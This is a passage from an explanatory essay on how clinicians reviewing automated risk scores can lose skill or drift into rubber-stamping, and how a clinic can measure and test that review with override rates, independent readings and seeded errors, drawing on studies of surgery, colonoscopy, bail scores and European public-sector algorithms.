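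Nobody has tested the method, and all the cases are hypothetical. In both main cases, the AI's judgment is the more cautious one. The opposite disagreement, in which the score is low but a student is worried, is more harmful at the invented clinic, but the same questions work for it.

### Less practice at judging unaided

A junior who mostly confirms scores for a year may get no better at judging patients. The organisational researcher Matt Beane saw something similar in operating theatres. For a study published in 2019, he observed surgical training at five sites for two years and interviewed people at 13 leading teaching hospitals. In open surgery, the surgeon needs a trainee's hands, so trainees learn by doing more and more of the operation. With a surgical robot, one surgeon can control the instruments alone, so the trainees he studied mostly watched. Only a minority became competent,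 partly by practising with less supervision than the rules required.

Callen Anthony found a similar division of work among investment bankers. Junior analysts used software to produce company valuations and passed them to senior colleagues to interpret. This saved the seniors time and spared the juniors difficult work, but the juniors didn't learn how the valuations worked or when to doubt them. The bankers' work is closer to a weekly score review than robotic surgery is, because their software produces an assessment that someone has to interpret, while a surgical robot only moves instruments.

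Established skills may fade too, which researchers call deskilling. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They looked only at colonoscopies done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

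The estimated fall was six points, but it could plausibly be anywhere from about two to ten. The researchers compared two periods and did not randomise anyone, so the fall could also have other causes, such as a change in the patients or a heavier workload. Sánchez treats it as a signal that needs confirmation. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found that few studies mention deskilling and that researchers have not evaluated it systematically over time.

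Reviewers have to catch the system's errors, so unaided judgement is the skill a clinic most needs them to keep. In other jobs, losing a skill might not matter if good software is always available. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, similar software raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%, a gain more than twice the size of the Polish loss.

Giving students that practice takes little extra effort. A student who reads 12 cases a week on a ten-week placement will make 120 judgements if the clinic hides each score until the student has written a decision. If students see the score first, they may do little more than agree with it. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that independent assessments could help to preserve diagnostic skill, but they didn't measure this.

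### Four staffing remedies and what they cost

The times below assume that a student needs 15 minutes for a case, including any telephone call, and that a senior clinician needs ten.

| Remedy | Extra time per week | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Juniors speak first | Almost none | They may already know what the senior thinks |
| A junior can send any case to a senior | 10 senior minutes per case | Juniors may not use the right |
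| Two juniors read each case separately | 3 student hours for 12 cases | Both may miss the same thing |
| A senior rereads some of the cases juniors agreed with | 20 minutes for two cases | Most of the errors juniors miss are in the other cases |

Having juniors speak first goes back at least to the Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from about 200 CE, which has judges in capital cases give their opinions starting with the most junior. Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s suggest why speaking order matters and why it helps to have an ally. Volunteers often agreed with a unanimous group that gave a plainly wrong answer about the length of a line. When one other person gave the right answer, the volunteers went along with the group only about a quarter as often. Two students who have each written down a concern are much better able to disagree with the group than one student alone.

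Junior reviewers and students should be able to refer a case to a senior colleague without proving that the score is wrong, because anyone who could prove it would have little need for help. Many hospitals have a similar rule for emergencies, which lets any member of staff call a special team because they are worried about a patient. The rule isn't enough by itself. In a 2005 trial at 23 Australian hospitals, staff with access to such a team called it for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went into intensive care. The teams did not significantly reduce the combined rate of deaths, cardiac arrests and unplanned intensive care admissions.

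A second reader helps most if the two readers work separately. Suppose each student at the invented clinic questions half of the wrong decisions they read and a tenth of the right ones. With the mix of cases chosen earlier, a week's 12 cases contain about 2.2 wrong decisions and 9.8 right ones. If the students' mistakes are independent, both miss a wrong decision a quarter of the time:

| | One student | Two students reading separately |
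|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions questioned | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Right decisions questioned | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Senior time at 10 minutes a case | 21 minutes | 35 minutes |

At best, the second student finds about one more wrong decision every two weeks. This takes three hours of student time and 14 minutes of senior time a week. If the students compare notes first, or both see the score before they read, they will tend to make the same mistakes and the second reading will add less.

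### The two students' week

The invented clinic can fit all four remedies into its hour. Before the meeting, each student reads the 12 cases separately, telephones patients where that might help, and writes a decision and one supporting fact before seeing the score. This takes each student three hours, which the clinic should put in their timetable.

At the meeting, the students present the three or four cases that either of them has questioned, and the senior clinician gives no opinion until they have finished. These cases take about 35 minutes. The senior then spends 20 minutes rereading two cases that neither student questioned and talks through the reasoning with them. Those two cases will include a missed error only about once every eight weeks, so rereading them does little to protect patients directly. It is worth the time mainly because it teaches the students and shows the senior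 what they overlook.

The students still can't override a score, but they can stop a refusal from taking effect. If either student questions a refusal, the patient gets a provisional place until the senior decides, even if the student can only say "concerned, can't yet explain". A needless provisional place does far less harm than a wrong refusal. If a student questions a place given on the basis of the score, the patient keeps it while the senior looks into the case.

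Someone other than the senior should grade the students. If the medical school can't arrange that, the senior should grade them on how well they found and reported facts, not on how often they agreed with the score or the final decision. Removing names from their written concerns wouldn't help, because with only two students everyone would know who wrote them.

The senior can open each meeting by asking the students to speak up if they think a decision is wrong, including the senior's. A student who is still worried after the senior has decided should be able to take the case to the named clinician outside the programme's budget, without asking the senior's permission.

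## Tracking and testing the review over the months

The review at the invented clinic could stop catching errors between March and December, even with the same reviewers and the same form. The people at the meeting might not notice, because they would be recording fewer errors, which can look as if the automated scores have become more accurate.

### How decline feeds itself

Suppose that the 36 cases the clinic reviews in three weeks contain six wrong decisions, and the reviewers catch three. Later they pay half as much attention and catch one or two. The log can't tell them whether the system made fewer errors or they missed more, because it records only the product of the two:

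errors found = wrong decisions in the cases × share that the reviewers catch

If they conclude that the system has improved, they have a reason to pay even less attention, and over the next few weeks they will seem to have been right.

| Period | Wrong decisions in 36 cases | Share caught | Errors found | Error rate the log suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review | 6 | 50% | 3 | 8% |
| Half the attention | 6 | 25% | 1.5 on average | 4% |
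| Half the attention and a worse system | 12 | 25% | 3 | 8% |

In the bottom row, the system makes twice as many errors as at the start, but the log looks the same as when the review was working. The low-prevalence effect probably makes reviewers miss even more errors, since people who seldom find anything stop looking sooner.

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, put a similar idea into a model of judges who see risk scores. In one version, the chance that a judge follows the next score is

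b − f(share of earlier scores the judge has seen to be wrong)

where b is the judge's starting tendency to follow scores and f grows with the share. The model assumes that the judge finds out about every mistake. The clinic's reviewers mostly know about the mistakes they catch, so they see an error rate of 8% when the true rate is 17%, and the rate they see falls as their attention does.

In another version, judges instead follow the score less if it flags more people as high-risk than they can deal with. These models are theoretical and don't show how strong either effect is in a clinic. But if reliance depends on what reviewers have seen so far, a two-month pilot is a poor guide to how they will behave after a year.

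The decline can also reverse. A reviewer who discovers that the system refused a place to a dying person will probably read the next dozen cases closely.

### Why outcomes don't correct it

Reviewers often don't hear about patients' outcomes, and a single outcome proves little, though outcomes should eventually expose a bad review. If a patient with a score of 22% is readmitted, the score may still have been right, since it implies that about one in five such patients will be. If a patient with a score of 40% gets a place on the programme and stays well, it's unclear whether the programme worked or she never needed it, because nobody sees what would have happened under the other decision.

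In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) analyse this problem for hospitals that track a model's accuracy. When a sepsis alert prompts a doctor to give antibiotics and they prevent the predicted septic shock, the prediction looks like a false alarm. The hospital could check the model on untreated patients only, but the more clinicians trust the model, the fewer high-risk patients go untreated. Feng and colleagues warn that too much trust may therefore delay the discovery that a model has got worse.

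They show that a check on untreated patients can still work if treatment depends only on the score and other recorded facts, or if any bias from the way clinicians choose whom to treat stays constant over time. A declining review can violate both conditions. Suppose 100 of the clinic's patients score about 20%, and 20 of them would be readmitted without a place. Careful reviewers give places to ten of the 100, including six of those 20. Of the remaining 90, 14 are readmitted, or 16%. If the reviewers stop looking, all 100 go without a place and 20% are readmitted. The clinic might then conclude that the system has got worse, when only the review has changed.

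Even prompt and complete feedback may not be enough. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments in which physicians treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because both groups responded in the same way. In the second experiment, the drug had no effect.

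| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with the drug, then without it | 70%, 20% | 70%, 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Drug's rated effectiveness for each group (0–100) | 69.5 and 51 | 67.6 and 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' treatment choices made the labels look right to anyone who only counted recoveries in each group. The physicians gave an effective drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 65% of that group would have recovered, compared with 48% of the others.

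That excuse doesn't apply to the second experiment, where 70% of patients recovered whatever the physicians did. The physicians had to compare treated patients with untreated ones to discover that the drug was useless, but on average they left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated. The clinic has the same problem if it gives a place to nearly everyone with a high score.

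The physicians had only the label and the outcomes to judge by, and the researchers didn't say whether anyone had validated the system. Vinas and colleagues accept that following the labels might have been a reasonable response to an unfamiliar disease. Each experiment was a single task, so neither shows what months of feedback would do. Still, these physicians learned the result of every decision immediately, which reviewers at a weekly meeting never will.

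In the first experiment, the physicians' stated opinion of the AI did not significantly predict how they treated patients. A staff survey about trust in the score is therefore unlikely to show whether the review is still working.

### How a lapse becomes normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how NASA and its contractor came to accept damaged seals before the Challenger launch, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. Hot gas was not supposed to erode the seals. When it did and the shuttle came home safely, engineers analysed the damage, judged it an acceptable risk, and started from that judgement when they assessed the next flight. According to Vaughan, the people involved were mostly following their organisation's procedures and did not think they were breaking rules.

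At the clinic, the senior clinician might leave after 40 minutes one week because of an emergency on the ward. No one complains, so leaving early seems safe again when an outpatient session overruns. By the summer, 40 minutes is the meeting's usual length. Each week without complaints makes that seem long enough, but a week in which the reviewers miss two errors usually passes without complaints too.

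Vaughan was explaining one disaster after the event, and organisations relax many rules without harm, sometimes because the rule was excessive. The clinic doesn't have to treat every short meeting as a serious failure, but it needs to record each departure from the original plan and compare the review with that plan, because a comparison with last month makes gradual change look small.

An outside inspection may not help much. In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued that auditors often check an organisation's controls because checking the work itself is difficult and expensive. Organisations then produce whatever the auditors can check, and the audit becomes a ritual that reassures people whether or not the work is any good. An auditor at the clinic might pull 50 forms and find a date, two signatures and a reason on each, even if the reviews were cursory.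 Power's book is an argument about how auditing spread, so it can't be used to estimate how many audits are empty. His warning also applies to any measure the clinic adopts. If managers judge reviewers by minutes per case, a reviewer can leave a record open without reading it.

Many hospitals may not have even a cursory review. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI, none of which reported a formal arrangement for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. Nearly all the projects had involved clinicians during development and testing, and some may have had an oversight arrangement after launch that the studies didn't mention.

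### What is known about change over time

Very little evidence follows the same reviewers for months or years, and the best of it shows people drifting away from the score. The law professor Megan Stevenson used more than one million criminal cases to study Kentucky's law on risk scores in bail decisions. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that the law changed how judges set bail at first, but that they gradually returned to their old habits. The Intercept (2020) reported that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, and that more than half of that gain had gone by the beginning of 2016.

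The judges may have had good reasons, since Stevenson found that missed court dates and crime before trial increased along with releases. Haim and Vaithianathan reported that the child protection teams used the score less over time, and those teams may also have learned about its limits.

These findings weaken any claim that people inevitably come to obey a score. But the judges and child protection teams made the decisions themselves, so they could return to their old ways of working. At a weekly review, the easiest course is to let the score's decision stand. If people tend to return to whatever takes least effort, reviewers will drift towards signing off on the score's decisions. This is a guess about human habits that neither study tested.

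The closest clinical evidence is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues (2026), in *We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?*, studied alerts that identified hospital patients at high risk of dying and prompted doctors to discuss the goals of care. Doctors could agree or disagree with each alert, and they disagreed in 15.7% of 1,830 responses between December 2020 and December 2024. The abstract gives one rate for all four years, so it doesn't show whether doctors became more or less willing to disagree.

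It does show that frequent disagreement doesn't prove a review is good. Keeping only the alerts that doctors agreed with predicted deaths within 30 days about as poorly as raising the alert threshold from 25% to 50%. It picked up more of the patients who later died than the higher threshold did, but it also produced more false alarms. Doctors who agreed with an alert were also much more likely to record a conversation about goals of care.

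Researchers have also done little to compare ways of monitoring a system after launch. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) described the evidence on monitoring methods as sparse and heterogeneous. This evidence and the small studies of fading skill make the self-reinforcing decline a reasonable fear. But a clinic can't use them to predict whether or how fast its own review will decline, so it has to measure it.

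### What an override rate can prove

The easiest thing to measure is the override rate, and *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* includes it in a list of what hospitals should monitor. Its meaning depends on two other numbers:

share of errors caught = override rate × override yield ÷ error rate

The share of errors that reviewers catch can't exceed the override rate divided by the error rate, because each override corrects at most one error. If 5% of the decisions under review are wrong and reviewers change 1% of the decisions, they catch at most a fifth of the errors. If only half of their overrides are right, they catch a tenth.

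A clinic can't tell from a low override rate alone that its review is failing. It also needs a separate estimate of how often the system is wrong. If the system is wrong in one case in 200, a 1% override rate is high enough to catch every error. After a year, the invented clinic might estimate from its random cases that the error rate is between 2% and 11%. With a 1% override rate on a similar mix of cases, the review would catch at most 50% of the errors if the true rate is 2%, and at most 9% if it is 11%.

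The override rate also depends on which cases are reviewed. About 18% of the decisions in the clinic's 12 chosen cases are wrong, compared with 5% on the whole list. If the clinic switched to random cases, its override rate should fall steeply even if the reviewers stayed as careful as before.

Three European systems outside medicine have published figures:

| System | What staff can or could change | Share changed |
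|---|---|---|
| VioGén, Spain | Police can raise the risk score of a woman who reports violence | About 5% |
| RisCanvi, Catalonia | Prison staff called validators decide an inmate's final risk level | 5% or less |
| Profiling of unemployed people, Poland (2014–2019) | Job centre clerks could change the category that determined a person's support | Just under 1% |

VioGén estimates whether a man who has attacked his partner or former partner will do so again, and the result affects how much police protection she gets. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces the 5% figure to a 2014 study, which found that officers kept the automatic score in 95% of cases. According to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), officials were still giving a figure of about 95%. Officers may have behaved the same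 way for ten years, or people may have been repeating one old statistic.

*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) says that officers mostly trusted the score despite warning signs, and calls this automation bias. The 95% figure alone can't establish that. The Star, which carried findings by The New York Times, reports a judicial review of 98 killings in which VioGén had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. This is alarming, but the review covers only women who were killed. If most women who report violence get those ratings, many of the women killed will have had them too, even if the score ranks risk fairly well. About 14% of women rated at low risk reported being harmed again, but that doesn't mean 14% of the ratings were wrong, because some women correctly rated at low risk will still be harmed. The missing figure is how often officers had a warning sign that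 should have changed the rating.

Juan José López-Ossorio, a psychologist who helped develop VioGén, told ABC News that officers with long experience of the tool tend to trust it, and that it reduces the bias in their own judgements. That would be a good reason for a low override rate. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, cites earlier work suggesting a more worrying reason, that officers question the score less when they have more work. If so, some of their agreement is due to their workload rather than the danger the woman is in.

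The Spanish interior ministry dismissed the audit because it was based on 31 interviews, compared with more than five million risk evaluations, according to an elDiario.es article in the AI Incident Database. That criticism is fair for what Eticas concluded from the interviews, but it doesn't apply to the 95% figure, which came from the 2014 study.

Eticas also writes at one point that 95% of officers left the score alone, but 95% is the share of scores left unchanged. An override rate of 5% could mean that every officer changes one score in 20, or that one officer in ten changes half of theirs and the rest change none. The second pattern is much worse for a woman whose officer never changes a score, so an organisation should look at the override rate for each reviewer.

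Jordi Camps of the Catalan justice department estimated that RisCanvi's result matches the validators' decision "in 95% of cases, if not more", according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. An official report from 2014 put the tool's specificity at 57%, which means it rated 43% of the people who did not reoffend as medium or high risk. If validators change only one level in 20, they can't have corrected many of these errors. However, most of the errors probably result from the limits of prediction, and no one reading the file could have spotted them.

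A better test of the RisCanvi review is whether validators corrected the algorithm where it was wrong. The audit firm Dribia examined data from 2015 to 2020 and found that the algorithm failed to detect that inmates under 30 who had been violent in prison were likely to reoffend, Euronews (2024) reported. If validators raised the risk level more often for those inmates than for others, their few changes were made where they were needed. The justice department could check this from its own records.

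The Polish figure is the lowest and the easiest to interpret, because there is other evidence about why clerks agreed. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that they mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned a change. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* adds that the software recorded every change and that clerks were supposed to type a justification. In a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% concluded that the system should change. Given those views, the system's quality does not explain why clerks accepted over 99% of its results. The rate still doesn't show how many individual profiles were wrong.

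### Measuring the review itself

The clinic can learn more by using several measures with different weaknesses. The easiest to collect is the time spent on each case, which the record system usually logs. These times can reveal that a case went unread, but they can't confirm that someone read it. An average can also hide very short readings, since a mean of five minutes over 12 cases could come from two cases at 20 minutes and ten at two minutes. The clinic should therefore look at the shortest times and at whether the reviewers opened the original letters and test results.

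Independent first readings provide two more numbers: how often the reviewer's first decision conflicts with the score, and how often the reviewer then gives way. They are most useful together:

| Conflicts with the score | Reviewers who give way | What may have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Steady | The system has got worse, or the patients have changed |
| Steady | Rising | Reviewers have started to defer |
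| Falling | Steady | The system has improved, reviewers can guess the score, or first readings have become careless |

The written facts help distinguish between the explanations in the bottom row. Careless first readings tend to repeat the same phrase, and a reviewer who writes "refuse" for nearly everyone will agree with a system that refuses most people.

A clinic that can't do a first reading of every case could do one for some cases. For AI-drafted consultation notes, *Beyond Time Saved* suggests that clinicians write their own brief version of about one note in 20 before they look at the draft. At 12 cases a week, one in 20 gives only about 30 readings a year, so the clinic would need to do first readings for a larger share of its cases.

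To calculate the override yield, someone has to decide which overrides were right. A clinician who doesn't attend the meeting could read a mixture of overrides and agreements three months later, with the newer notes but without knowing what the reviewers decided. The yield will still be imprecise because there are few overrides. If reviewers override two decisions a week and five of the first 26 prove right, the yield is 19%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 38%. The low end is below the 10% bar for giving a refused patient a place, so after three months the clinic still couldn't be sure that these overrides do more good than harm. A yield of 95% would also be a bad sign for this type of decision, because it would suggest that reviewers override only when they are nearly certain and miss many worthwhile overrides.

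Because the two students read the same cases separately, the clinic can also estimate how many errors both of them miss. Biologists use the same method to count fish. Suppose that over 20 weeks each student finds 22 wrong decisions, which the senior clinician confirms, and that 11 of them are the same. The second student found half of the first student's errors, so probably finds about half of all errors, and the total is about

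22 × 22 ÷ 11 = 44

Together the students found 33 different errors, so both missed about 11. The method assumes that one student's chance of finding an error doesn't depend on whether the other found it. In practice some errors are obvious to everyone, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. If the overlap had been 16, the estimated total would have been only 30, so the clinic should treat the result as a minimum. It also leaves out errors that neither student could have found from the information they had.

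### Testing with seeded errors

With seeded errors, the clinic can measure the catch rate directly, because it knows how many wrong decisions it put in. Other fields have done this for years: airport security software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, and medical laboratories test samples whose correct values an outside body already knows. The mammograms that researchers slipped into radiologists' ordinary work were a test of this kind.

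The clinic could build its seeds from old cases in which specific evidence, such as a discharge letter the system never processed, showed that the decision was wrong. It should include every type of error it expects reviewers to catch. Two clinicians from outside the meeting should agree on the right answer, and a few colleagues with plenty of time should try the cases first. The reviewers' 40% is respectable if these colleagues catch only half the errors, but poor if they catch nearly all of them.

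A handful of seeds gives only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If reviewers catch 4 out of 10, the estimate is 40%, but the 95% interval runs from about 17% to 69%, which is consistent with either a weak review or a good one. With 16 out of 40, the interval narrows to about 26–55%, but reaching 40 seeds at one a week takes most of a year.

The clinic can act sooner if it sets a rule in advance. Suppose it expects reviewers to catch half of the seeds and decides to investigate if they catch six or fewer out of 20. If the true catch rate is still 50%, the chance of a false alarm is about 6%. If attention has halved and the rate is 25%, the clinic has about a 79% chance of detecting the decline. It could easily miss a smaller one.

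The test also needs some seeded cases where the decision is right, since reviewers who object to everything will catch every error. It should record how far each seeded error got through the steps of the review. Suppose a student opened the revealing letter in 32 of 40 seeded cases, wrote down the decisive fact in 22, and still objected in 18 after seeing the score, and the meeting changed the decision in 16. The most cases were lost between opening the letter and noticing what it says. Training the students to speak up would recover two to four cases, while more time or better presentation of the letters might recover up to ten.

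Seeds can't test everything. For example, a student can't telephone an invented patient unless someone plays the part. Seeds also tend to be more clear-cut than real mistakes, and reviewers may learn to recognise them, so the measured catch rate is probably higher than the rate for real mistakes.

### Seeding without harm

A fictitious case in a clinical system can do damage if, for example, a nurse phones a family about it or the invented patient takes the last place on the programme. The clinic should put seeded cases only into the review screen and block them from producing letters, appointments or places. It must never put a false score or note in a current patient's record, even for an hour. Someone outside the review team should hold the list of seeded cases and be able to withdraw them at once. If a case is built from an old record, the clinic should also change the details and get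 approval from whoever is responsible for data protection.

Seeds also take review time from real patients. If one of the 12 weekly cases is a seed, the 11 real cases contain about 2.0 wrong decisions, compared with 2.2 in 12 real cases. At a 50% catch rate, the review corrects about one fewer error every 11 weeks. To make up for that, seeding would have to raise the catch rate on real cases to about 55%. Seeding may well do this, because reviewers find errors more often and learn what they missed, but nobody has shown it for a weekly review. A clinic that can spare five more minutes should add the seed as a thirteenth case.

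Reviewers who discover a secret test may reasonably feel that managers were trying to trap them, and may be less open about real mistakes. The clinic should tell everyone beforehand that some cases will be seeds, without saying which. People will probably read more carefully as a result, which makes the test a little less realistic but benefits patients for as long as the testing lasts.

The person who holds the list should reveal each seeded case at the end of the meeting, before anyone acts on it, and show the team where the decisive fact was. Managers should receive results for the team as a whole, and these should not affect pay, discipline or the students' grades. A reviewer who repeatedly misses errors still needs help, and if that doesn't work, the clinic should give the job to someone else.

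If staff or an ethics committee rejects seeding, an outside clinician can reread a random sample of the cases that the reviewers passed. This involves no deception and may help a real patient. It takes more clinical time than seeding for each error found, and the outside clinician can miss the same things as the reviewers.

### Responding to the warning signs

The measures are of little use unless the clinic decides beforehand what it will do about them. The right response depends on where the review is failing:

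| Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|
| Many readings under two minutes, or original records left unopened | Review fewer cases, or protect more time |
| Reviewers open the right record but miss seeded errors | Try shorter sessions and training first, then different reviewers |
| Reviewers write the right decision first, then give way to the score | Have someone else chair the meeting, and look for pressure from managers |
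| One reviewer almost never overrides, while others with similar cases do | Have a colleague reread some of that reviewer's cases |
| Most overrides give places to patients just below the threshold, and most prove right | Lower the threshold |
| First readings conflict with the score more often, and later checks support the reviewers | Stop the score from deciding those cases until someone has found the fault |
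| Seeded wrong decisions change about as rarely as right ones, even after changes to the review | Stop claiming that clinicians check the decisions |

More time is the obvious remedy for most of these, but it won't help if the revealing fact isn't in the record.

If reviewers keep adding patients who score 27% or 28%, lowering the threshold would give the same help to patients with those scores whose cases nobody read. A lower threshold also uses up places, so the clinic should first check that the pattern holds in randomly chosen cases near the threshold. The patients whom reviewers added may not be typical, because reviewers picked them for their worrying notes.

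The last response is the hardest for an organisation to accept. The invented clinic would have to delete "reviewed by our clinical team" from its letters to patients, tell them that software made the decision, and name a person they can ask to reconsider it. It would then have to decide whether the score is safe enough to use without clinical review, with prior testing and audits of the kind Green and Price propose, or whether clinicians should make the decisions themselves. In the European Union, the admission could also bring the decisions under the GDPR's rule on solely automated processing. Because an organisation has good reason to delay this admission, the test results should go to someone who doesn't answer to the programme's managers.
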